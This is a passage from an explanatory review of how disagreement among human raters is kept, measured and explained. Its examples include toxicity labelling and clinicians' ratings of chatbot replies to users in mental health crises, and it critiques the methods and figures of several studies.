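2. Have the developer fill 12 seats, for example by giving six to women and six to men, or by reserving some for people the comment is about.
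3. Draw people from the dataset who fit the seats, predict each one's score, and average the 12 scores.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and report the middle result, along with how much the juries varied.

A 12-person jury with the same proportions as the ten-person panel would have about five members with lived experience and would accept the crisis reply. If jurors kept voting with their group, giving seven seats to people with lived experience would reverse the decision. The software can search for the smallest change in membership that reverses a verdict, so a developer could find out how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury. It does not fill seats when the dataset has too few people from the required group, so four raters with lived experience could not supply a jury that needs seven.

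Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individuals' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for everyone who rates a comment. A version given people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from those histories. The standard model was especially inaccurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning.

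The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed 16 of the juries. These were more diverse than the dataset's raters, with 2.9 times the share of non-white members. On average, 13.6% of decisions switched between toxic and non-toxic, mostly on comments that people already disagreed about more than usual.

The 13.6% figure comes from a comparison with the standard model, not with a jury drawn in the dataset's original proportions. Both the prediction method and the mix of people changed, so some of the 13.6% may come from the method alone. The changed decisions are also not necessarily better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who seats racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can object to it.

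The word "jury" also overstates what the method does. Real jurors hear the case and argue with each other, but nobody in this jury has seen the comment. The system predicts how 12 people would have rated it from their other ratings. An average error of 0.61 is a big improvement, but still large on a scale where one point separates "non-toxic" from "slightly toxic". A mental health developer who used such a jury would be relying on predictions of patients' judgments, so telling the public that patients had approved the replies would be misleading.

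### Scoring models against the raters

Benchmarks can keep disagreement too, by comparing a model's predictions with the full set of ratings. Researchers have run competitions for this purpose since 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The two tasks were to predict the soft label for each item and to predict each rater's individual response.

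The organizers stopped using cross-entropy to score the soft labels because it has some counterintuitive properties. For example, in the loss table above, a perfect prediction of the 60–40 split still scores 0.67, while a perfect prediction of a unanimous item would score 0. For the irony data, they switched to the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. Predicting 50–50 for the crisis reply gives a distance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, predicting certain acceptance gives 0.8, and a perfect prediction gives 0. For rating scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also considers how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gave a 5, predicting a 4 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

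Teams did reasonably well at predicting soft labels. On irony, the winner's average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that predicts the same common split for every item. Predicting individual raters' labels was much harder. The winner got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong and the baseline 31.6%, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline. The irony data came from 506 raters, with about five per item.

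Results were far better on the two datasets where the same four people had labeled everything and explained their labels in writing. On one of them, the error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. The most successful teams used the explanations, so the error rate would probably be higher for new replies that nobody has rated or explained yet.

The three best systems overall first predicted each rater's labels, then built the soft label from those predictions. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), made its predictions by showing a large language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. The winning team also found that such examples helped a great deal, but demographic details made almost no difference.

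All of this depends on having earlier labels from the person whose judgment is being predicted. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition can't show how well a system would predict someone who has given it no labels, as is true of nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. None of the four datasets is about mental health, where the raters a developer most wants to understand may have provided the fewest labels.

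### When the methods meet contested posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. The researchers reanalyzed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, in which three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on almost half of the posts. The researchers trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one that predicted each of 106 raters' labels separately and averaged the predictions.

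| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Confidence when wrong on hate-or-offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

All three models lost 22 to 28 percentage points on the split posts, and separating the raters widened the gap. Only the models' confidence improved. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the problem and that developers have to change how they collect labels, for instance by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm and recruiting raters from the communities the posts are about.

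The recommendations are sensible, but the accuracy figures support them less strongly than they seem to. Accuracy requires one correct label per post, and on a split post that is the majority's label. Suppose two thirds of all people would call a post hateful and one third would call it offensive. A new human rater would then match the majority only 67% of the time, which wouldn't mean the rater had failed. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the test itself. Soft labels and separate raters are meant to represent the minority as well as the majority, but they lose accuracy whenever they give the minority's label. The third model also averaged all its raters before answering, which undoes much of the separation. A jury might have done better, but HateXplain has no information about its raters that could be used to choose one.

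The study's headline number can also be read in more than one way. Of 950 split posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers take this as a sign that people draw the line between the two in different places, which is plausible. But "offensive" is the middle category, so a rater can disagree with it in either direction, and some disagreement would concentrate around it on almost any three-step scale.

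The improvement in confidence deserves more credit than the researchers give it, because a model that is wrong about a contested case is much better off unsure. A moderation system that is wrong with 71% confidence will probably act on its own, but at 50% it can send the post to a person.

### More than one acceptable reply

Asking raters to pick the best reply can lose disagreement before any ratings are aggregated. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three AI replies to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, such as religion, language and work. Three people rated each prompt, and they could mark as many replies acceptable as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. Keeping only the top reply would have discarded the others that most raters accepted.

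Chua and colleagues illustrate the point with the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are reasonable, and people from different parts of the country may well prefer different ones.

The 79% is less informative than it looks, though. Participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If each of them had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The figure mainly shows that people found most replies acceptable. It can't show that the accepted replies reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. The evidence for distinct viewpoints comes from the participants' written reasons. For example, some accepted a reply to a question about a village proverb because it presented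 the proverb as a gentle invitation, where others might see an insult.

Even so, a form that makes people choose one reply works badly for those who accept two thirds of the replies they see. In the ten-rater example, someone might find both the crisis reply and the listening reply acceptable but slightly prefer the listening reply. A forced choice would record that person as opposing the crisis reply. A developer who asked about each reply separately would learn that only four people object to the crisis reply, and could ask them why.

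### How many raters a project needs

A soft label from a few people is a poor estimate of what a larger group thinks. If 60% of all potential raters would accept a reply, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, making the reply look uncontroversial. A panel of ten will have a majority against it 17% of the time. A model trained to match such labels precisely is therefore trained partly on sampling error.

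Splits between groups are even easier to misread. If four people on a panel of ten have lived experience and four people reject a reply, there is a one in 210 chance that they are the same four when lived experience has nothing to do with it. A single match is therefore fairly convincing, but a developer with 1,000 such splits should expect about five matches by accident, and more if it also checks age, gender and profession.

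Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found the same weakness in existing datasets. They looked for groupings of raters that would explain why opinions on a comment split into opposing camps. In datasets with five or six ratings per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers grouped the raters. These datasets include the one behind jury learning, where having 17,280 raters in total didn't make up for having only five on each comment.

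Estimates of how many are enough vary with what the developer wants to know.

| Purpose | Raters per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the overall split in training | About 10 | Kohli |
| Finding a statistically clear majority between two labels | At least 12 | Basile and colleagues |
| Getting a stable spread of labels for medical sentences | 15 | Aroyo and Welty |
| Linking polarization to groups of raters | Up to 20 | Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos |
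| Ranking items by how much people disagree | 20 to 50 | Kohli |

Mental health projects fall well short of these numbers. K-Bench had at least three clinical ratings per conversation, and CounselBench had five per answer. Most developers couldn't get twenty psychiatrists to rate each reply, and twenty people with recent experience of psychosis might be even harder to find. Developers with a fixed budget must also choose between more raters per reply and more replies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt, which found that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options, a large budget can be better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling old ones.

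A developer could compromise by collecting three ratings for most replies and twenty for a random sample. The sample has to be random because adding raters only where the first three disagreed would miss contested replies on which those three happened to agree. A good sample would at least give the developer a rough estimate of how much disagreement the three-rating labels miss, and the developer would not have to assume that a two-to-one vote means 67% of raters would agree.

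### Careless ratings and private lives

Someone who clicks at random also produces disagreement, so keeping every rating means keeping the random ones too. Plank calls separating errors from real variation an important open challenge, and nobody has fully solved it since.

Aroyo and Welty check whether a rater regularly disagrees with the crowd and also lacks like-minded colleagues. They first set aside the least clear items, so that raters don't look careless just because they were given a confusing batch. They report that their checks were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality raters. In the ten-person panel, the four raters with lived experience would pass because they agree with each other. A single such rater could have been mistaken for a careless one, as a lone dissenter is in Dawid and Skene's model. The check is therefore safest for groups that already have several members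 on the panel, which are seldom the groups a developer is at risk of ignoring.

Asking for reasons works better for a lone dissenter. One of the datasets in the 2025 competition came from a project in which four raters explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation made sense. A rater who rejects her own earlier reasoning has probably found a mistake, while one who stands by it probably meant the label she gave. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, which is weaker evidence of the same kind. In disputes over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% of the pairs had highlighted mostly the same words. Many of these disputes therefore probably didn't come from misreading, though a rater can highlight the right words and still choose a label carelessly.

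*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical alternative that divides differences between labels into several sources, including the difficulty of the item, a rater's general leanings and passing circumstances. The framework also helps researchers judge whether a task fits one shared truth or a different truth for each person. All of these checks need the individual ratings. A majority vote also includes careless labels, and a developer who keeps only the result cannot find them.

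Privacy is a harder problem in mental health than in most fields, because the useful information about a rater may be a diagnosis or a suicide attempt. Removing names isn't enough to protect raters. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a birth date, sex and ZIP code are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Raters are even easier to identify in small panels. Some demographic categories in the study by Chua and colleagues contained only one person, so publishing ratings by category would have revealed that person's opinions on race and religion. The researchers kept identifying details separate from the data they analyzed. Written reasons can also identify raters. If someone explains a rating by describing the night the police came, anyone who was there may recognize them.

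Developers can limit what they publish to broad groups with a minimum number of members, or let outside researchers see the details under contract. Both options limit how the data can be used. For example, filling a jury seat reserved for someone who has been hospitalized with psychosis requires the kind of detail a cautious developer would withhold. Raters should probably decide for themselves, item by item, which details to share, and a project that asks people about the worst period of their lives should be willing to lose some data when they refuse.

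### What to do with a split

Gordon and colleagues also criticize soft labels on practical grounds. A developer who learns that 60% of people would call a comment toxic still doesn't know whether to remove it. The number leaves out who disagrees and why, which the decision usually depends on. Their own method has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the jury.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that a system should pass a case to a person when it predicts that raters will disagree. This suits content moderation, where a post can often wait an hour, but the sleepless user is waiting for an answer now. Passing the conversation to a person might also mean offering the hotline again, which is what the four raters objected to.

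The four dissenters' reasons are more useful here than the 60% acceptance rate. They objected to the crisis reply sending the user back to a service that had already gone badly, not to its direct question about suicide. The six who accepted the reply may not particularly care whether it suggests a phone call, as long as the user has some way to reach help tonight. A developer who had kept the ratings and the reasons could write a new reply that asks the direct question, acknowledges the police visit and looks for a different way to reach a person, then have the same ten people rate it. A developer with only the majority label would have had no reason to try, because the crisis reply had already passed.

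Some disagreements between raters can't be resolved by rewriting the reply. If one rater rejects every reply that mentions a hotline and another rejects every reply that doesn't, as may happen, the developer has to decide which rater to overrule.

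## Whether clinicians' disagreement is error or a difference in standards

Overruling a rater who wants a hotline number in every reply might correct a mistake, or it might impose one defensible standard on someone who holds another. If mistakes cause most of the disagreement among clinicians, clearer criteria and better training can reduce it, and a single clinical standard is still possible. But training can't settle how much risk to accept to keep a suicidal user talking. Studies of clinicians' ratings show signs of both kinds of disagreement, and of a third that arises when clinicians picture the user differently.

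### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues make the most detailed case for a clash of standards. Their three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing what each score in the rubric meant and comparing their scores on practice replies. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They rated every reply on all eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

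| Factor | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
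| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

An ICC below 0.40 counts as poor agreement, and no factor reached 0.30. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. Rater C wanted replies to consider the user's culture and be open about the limits of AI. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters hold three coherent clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores reflects nobody's judgment.

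The best example is the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply explains what an AI model can and can't do. Rater C scored 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interview, rater C said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI model and not a professional, because nobody knows how isolated a user is or whom they might consult next. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and a psychiatrist could reasonably hold either view.

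But the rubric made the gap wider than necessary. A score of 2 is for a reply with no disclaimer that also "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 is for a reply that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when the user needs it. Many replies have no disclaimer, don't diagnose anyone and sensibly suggest seeing a professional, so they fit half of each description. Separate yes-or-no questions about whether a reply had a disclaimer and whether it overstepped would probably have removed most of the disagreement about what the replies contained, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

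### Weak points in the case for a clash of standards

Three raters are too few to establish three philosophies. With only one rater for each, the data can't distinguish a safety-first school of psychiatry from rater A's personal habits. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), a news article from the university's AI institute, describes the three philosophies as the clinical frameworks in use today, but a fourth psychiatrist might have used a different one. The article reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, so the disagreement probably isn't peculiar to these three raters. However, an informal poll can't show why the audience split, and the presenters may have picked replies likely to divide the room.

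Part of the disagreement is a constant gap between strict and lenient raters. The ICC used here counts that gap as disagreement, but a developer can remove it by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. For boundaries, the published figures imply that this would raise the ICC from 0.087 to about 0.27, which is still poor. This estimate assumes that rater B's scores, whose spread the paper doesn't give, varied about as much as rater A's. For active listening, the ICC was only 0.295 even though the three raters' averages were within 0.40 points of each other, which left little gap to remove.

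The same gap explains why raters A and C seem to conflict directly on boundaries. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and to 96% of the replies that rater A gave a 4, so rater C's score barely depended on rater A's.

The replies may also have been too similar. Most scored well on harm, so the psychiatrists had few dangerous replies to recognize, which probably lowered the ICC. Including many more bad replies would have raised it, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed as much about the kind of replies that current models mostly write, which are the ones a developer needs to compare.

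In Jafari and colleagues' results, the three psychiatrists disagreed most, by a small margin, about replies to users with hallucinations, although the paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. The figures below give the typical gap between their scores, in points on the five-point scale.

| Subject of the reply | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.602 |
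| Suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Self-harm | 0.566 |
| Delusions | 0.564 |
| ADHD | 0.461 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about both psychosis and suicide than about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

The most damaging problem is that Jafari and colleagues read their harm scale backwards. They treat a high score as a sign of danger, and describe rater C as finding the replies both more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did, but their rubric defines a severity score of 5 as "No foreseeable harm". Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest of the three, so rater C considered the replies safer than the other raters did. Rater C also appears to be the strictest psychiatrist only because of two factors, boundaries and empathy. Without them, rater C averages 4.01, which is higher than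 rater B's 3.82.

A psychiatrist who sees little danger but wants warmer, more candid replies still has a consistent outlook, but not the one the researchers describe. The error shows how easily a plausible philosophy can be fitted to almost any set of averages. The raters may also have scored each reply partly on a general impression. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although a reply can easily be warm without mentioning that it comes from an AI model.

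The study makes a convincing case that the psychiatrists had different standards for whether an AI model must identify itself, because what they said in interviews matches how they scored. For the other factors, it shows that they disagreed, but not how much of the disagreement came from different standards rather than error.

### A larger test in general medicine

When OpenAI built HealthBench, it had physicians judge whether replies met particular criteria, so that it could compare their judgments with those of its automated judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one conversation, one reply and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

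The two researchers use terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about inconsistent professional judgment. *Level noise* comes from differences in general strictness, as when one physician passes fewer replies than another. *Pattern noise* comes from differences in how individuals respond to particular cases, so that two equally strict physicians fail different replies. *Occasion noise* is inconsistency within one person, who might judge the same reply differently at another time.

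| Source of variation in the judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness (level noise) | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Level noise was very small. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. On the boundaries factor, by contrast, the gap between the psychiatrists' averages accounts for more than half of the variation. A rater's general strictness has less room to affect a yes-or-no answer about a specific criterion than a five-point rating of a broad quality.

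Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the unexplained 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise, but this overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the case, so the unexplained share also includes ordinary differences between replies, such as when both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't. A rough correction uses the fact that, for yes-or-no judgments, the variation within a case is half the rate at which two raters disagree. Here that is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or 61%. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 59% of the variation as pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 23 points of the unexplained share are differences between replies that physicians agreed on.

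The low figure for level noise doesn't rule out competing philosophies. Suppose one physician fails every reply that leaves out a hotline number, and another fails every reply that pushes the hotline on someone who has refused it. Over many conversations, both might pass about three quarters of the replies. They would look equally strict even though their standards conflict, and their disagreement would count as pattern noise.

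One result hints that physicians' standards differ. When the researchers allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, these individual differences explained roughly 8% of the variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. General strictness explained less than a third as much. Physicians apparently apply particular criteria in their own ways, though some may have read the wording differently.

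The data offer little further help in separating error from a difference in standards, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians. Two physicians might disagree about whether the listening reply offers the sleepless user a way to reach human help. The one who says no might believe that only a phone number would do, or might have skimmed past the question about someone the user could stand to tell. Either way, the dataset would contain one yes and one no. More physicians would show whether the objection is common, but only a repeat judgment would show whether the same physician would make it again, and nobody judged the same case twice.

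### Different pictures of the same user

Before HealthBench's physicians made these judgments, other panels of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the source of uncertainty. In some, the user had left out relevant information or phrased the question unclearly, while in others the information was adequate but medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases.

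| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or unclear information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine ambiguity made no detectable difference. The second result is plausible because physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply admits the evidence is mixed.

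In the first result, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes have some other cause. The comparison also doesn't adjust for HealthBench applying different criteria to different kinds of conversation, so some of the extra disagreement may come from criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether a reply asked for enough context.

Missing information could explain some of the psychiatrists' disagreements, even if none of them was careless and they all shared the same values. Rater C complained in the interview that nobody knew users' circumstances, and that those circumstances affect the risk. One psychiatrist reading the sleepless user's message might picture someone whose partner is asleep in the next room, while another pictures someone alone with a gun in the house. Even if both apply the same standard, the first could reasonably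 accept the listening reply and the second reject it.

If a developer gave raters the missing facts, their scores would probably move closer together. But the chatbot rarely has those facts when it answers, so the raters would be judging an easier situation than the real one. It would be more useful to ask them whether the reply is acceptable if the user lives alone, and again if the user doesn't. Raters who give the same pair of answers share a standard, even if their original scores differed. Their answers would also show whether the model should have asked a question before offering anything else.

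### Agreement by rule

Clinicians can agree much more often if the rubric is specific. The clearest example is VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test from the mental health company Spring Health. An appendix to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which licensed clinicians used an early version of the rubric to rate simulated conversations. Their ratings differed more often than not. The researchers blamed limited training and unclear rating options, and revised both. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports the results of the later validation.

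| | 2025 pilot | 2026 validation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6, all from Spring Health |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training, calibration, and feedback between batches |
| Rating form | Early rubric with unclear options | 30 defined items that determine the ratings |
| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% |

Krippendorff's alpha in the validation was 0.77, far higher than any value Jafari and colleagues found. Nobody can say how much the clearer rubric contributed, because the conversations also differed between the two rounds, and the six colleagues may share an employer's approach to managing risk, as Bentley acknowledges.

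The rubric also settles some disputed questions in advance. If a chatbot never mentions that it is an AI model, the rubric rates this as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Raters A and C would have to give such a reply the same rating even if they still disagreed, because someone else had already chosen between their views.

VERA-MH can rate a conversation as having high potential for harm if the chatbot gives no crisis resource when one is needed, or if it doesn't address the user's reasons for not using one. Of the two replies to the sleepless user, the listening reply would probably fail for the first reason and the crisis reply for the second. A clinician who strongly preferred one of them could not record that preference on that part of the form.

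Raters still disagreed on some ratings after all this preparation. They disagreed most about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, an area where raters of other mental health rules have also had trouble agreeing. In 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". A single oversight could produce even these opposite ratings, because the worst single item determines the rating for a whole dimension. For example, one clinician may have noticed a missing phone number that the other overlooked.

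In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler form to assess replies to users with psychosis. Working with psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They tried the questions on a few examples and refined those with low agreement between raters. Two raters without clinical training then applied the final version to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. This shows that laypeople can apply the criteria consistently, but not that clinicians would endorse them.

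Some clinicians would probably not accept these criteria. Under them, a reply is at fault if it challenges a delusion, asks further questions about it, or gives any advice other than a referral. OpenAI, which also consulted clinicians, published an example of a good reply that would fail on two counts, because it contradicts the user's delusion and offers breathing exercises. Reese and colleagues cite clinical guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to reconsider their beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with a criterion against challenging delusions. Two groups of raters could therefore each apply their own rubric almost perfectly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

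Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement either. Psychiatry's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis, partly because clinicians used to diagnose the same patients differently. In the field trials for its fifth edition, DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Kappas across 23 diagnoses ranged from below 0.20 to nearly 0.80, and the kappa for major depression was 0.28. Some patients may have described their symptoms differently in the second interview. But the clinicians could question their patients, whereas Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had only a message and a reply. Kappas for diagnoses and ICCs for scores aren't directly comparable, but the field trials suggest that low agreement was a problem in psychiatry long before chatbots.

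### Disagreement when everyone has the same facts

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, came closer to isolating differences in standards. They gave 25 American physicians 50 written dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge them. Both options in each dilemma were medically reasonable. Each dilemma included the wishes of the patient or their representative and gave the physician little opportunity to postpone the decision. The physicians all saw the same facts and had no rubric for choosing.

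The physicians often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes. These figures don't show how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, because the researchers wrote the dilemmas to create conflicts between values.

Stronger evidence comes from how individual physicians weighed competing values. The researchers labeled each option by whether it promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and treating people fairly. They then estimated how much weight each physician gave each value across all 50 choices. Eleven of the 25 physicians clearly gave some values more weight than others. If none had such priorities, the test would have identified only one or two by chance. A preference that recurs across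 dilemmas as different as organ transplants and psychiatric holds is very unlikely to result from repeated mistakes.

The other 14 physicians may have had no strong priorities, or 50 answers may have been too few to reveal them. The weights also depend on the labels, and other physicians who relabeled the same dilemmas matched the original labels only 70% of the time. But the study supports the view that at least some physicians have stable, differing priorities when they make decisions. More information or a better definition wouldn't remove those differences, because the physicians already had the same information and weren't applying a definition.

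### Asking the same clinician twice

These studies point to four sources of disagreement, which call for different remedies.

| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A clinician overlooks the phone number in a reply | A second look, or more raters |
| Unclear criteria | One score covers both a missing disclaimer and an unwanted diagnosis | Separate, specific questions |
| Missing facts | Clinicians picture different users | More context, or a separate rating for each kind of user |
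| Different standards | One clinician wants every reply to identify itself as AI and another doesn't | Only a decision about whose standard applies |

Better rubrics can therefore make a single standard workable for questions such as whether a reply contains a crisis number or makes a diagnosis. They can also make clinicians' scores agree on whether the reply should have included the number, but only by deciding that for them. None of the studies shows how many disagreements are of this last kind, because none had clinicians rate the same reply twice.

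The most direct test would be to have clinicians judge the same replies twice. A developer could mix some old replies into a new batch a few weeks later, so that clinicians are less likely to remember their first answers. In HealthBench, two physicians disagree about 22% of the time. If this came entirely from occasion noise, the random variation in one person's judgment from one time to the next, a physician would contradict her own earlier answer as often as she contradicts a colleague. If it came entirely from stable differences between physicians, she would almost never contradict herself. If she contradicted herself 11% of the time, each would explain about half of the disagreement.

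Evidence from pathology suggests that clinicians may often contradict their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding between benign and cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pathologist who gives two different diagnoses for the same slide is unlikely to be applying a consistent standard to it. But judging whether a suicidal user needs a crisis line's phone number is a different task from judging cells under a microscope, and psychiatrists may be much more consistent at it.

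A clinician can misread a criterion the same way every time, so even a stable difference between raters isn't always a difference in standards. Developers could check for this with matched replies that differ in a single sentence. If the interviews describe the raters' standards correctly, adding "I'm an AI, not a mental health professional" to a reply should raise rater C's boundaries score sharply and rater A's only a little. Researchers should write such predictions down before the new ratings begin. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after they had finished rating, so the psychiatrists may have come up with principles afterward to explain their habits.

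If a matched pair confirms the prediction, the researchers can show each clinician the definition they were supposed to apply, along with the other clinician's reasons. A clinician who had misunderstood the definition will probably change their score, while one who understood it and still objects has a different standard.

Measuring how often physicians contradict themselves would take little extra work. HealthBench's physicians made an average of 327 judgments each. Asking all 186 physicians to repeat 20 judgments each would have added about 6% to the work and produced 3,720 pairs of answers, enough to estimate the rate of self-contradiction to within about one percentage point.

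## Whether a rater's background predicts the rating

Developers seldom know a rater's standard before hiring them, so they often recruit by background, hoping that a panel with enough women, Black raters and people under 30 will include different views of what is safe. Groups often differ in their average ratings, sometimes by enough to change a verdict, so whoever picks the panel also partly picks the standard. But a person's group is a poor predictor of how that person will rate, so a developer could fill every quota and still miss the view it was looking for.

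### Early studies of offensive language

Much of the early evidence comes from research on toxic comments. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people. Black raters gave those five an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. Participants then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. Squaring the published correlations, and converting the gender and race gaps to the same measure, shows roughly how much of the variation in offensiveness ratings each characteristic accounts for on its own.

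| Characteristic of the rater | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 20% |
| Conservative politics | 14% |
| Gender | 2–3% |
| Race (Black or white) | 1% |

Race would still account for only about 2% if the sample had contained equal numbers of Black and white people. But the comparison makes beliefs look more predictive than they are. The racism questionnaire measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts is a question about why there is no white history month. Someone who scores high on the questionnaire and sees nothing wrong with the post has more or less answered the same question twice. People may also have adjusted their questionnaire answers to fit the ratings they had just given.

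Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than other raters did, but found posts in African American English more offensive. Such differences can cancel out, so a group's average rating can be close to everyone else's even when the group disagrees about particular subjects.

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of raters who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two thirds of which the researchers selected because they mentioned one of the two groups. The pools differed little overall. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.99 times the African American pool's, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger for threats, where the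 odds ratios were 0.82 and 0.71, respectively.

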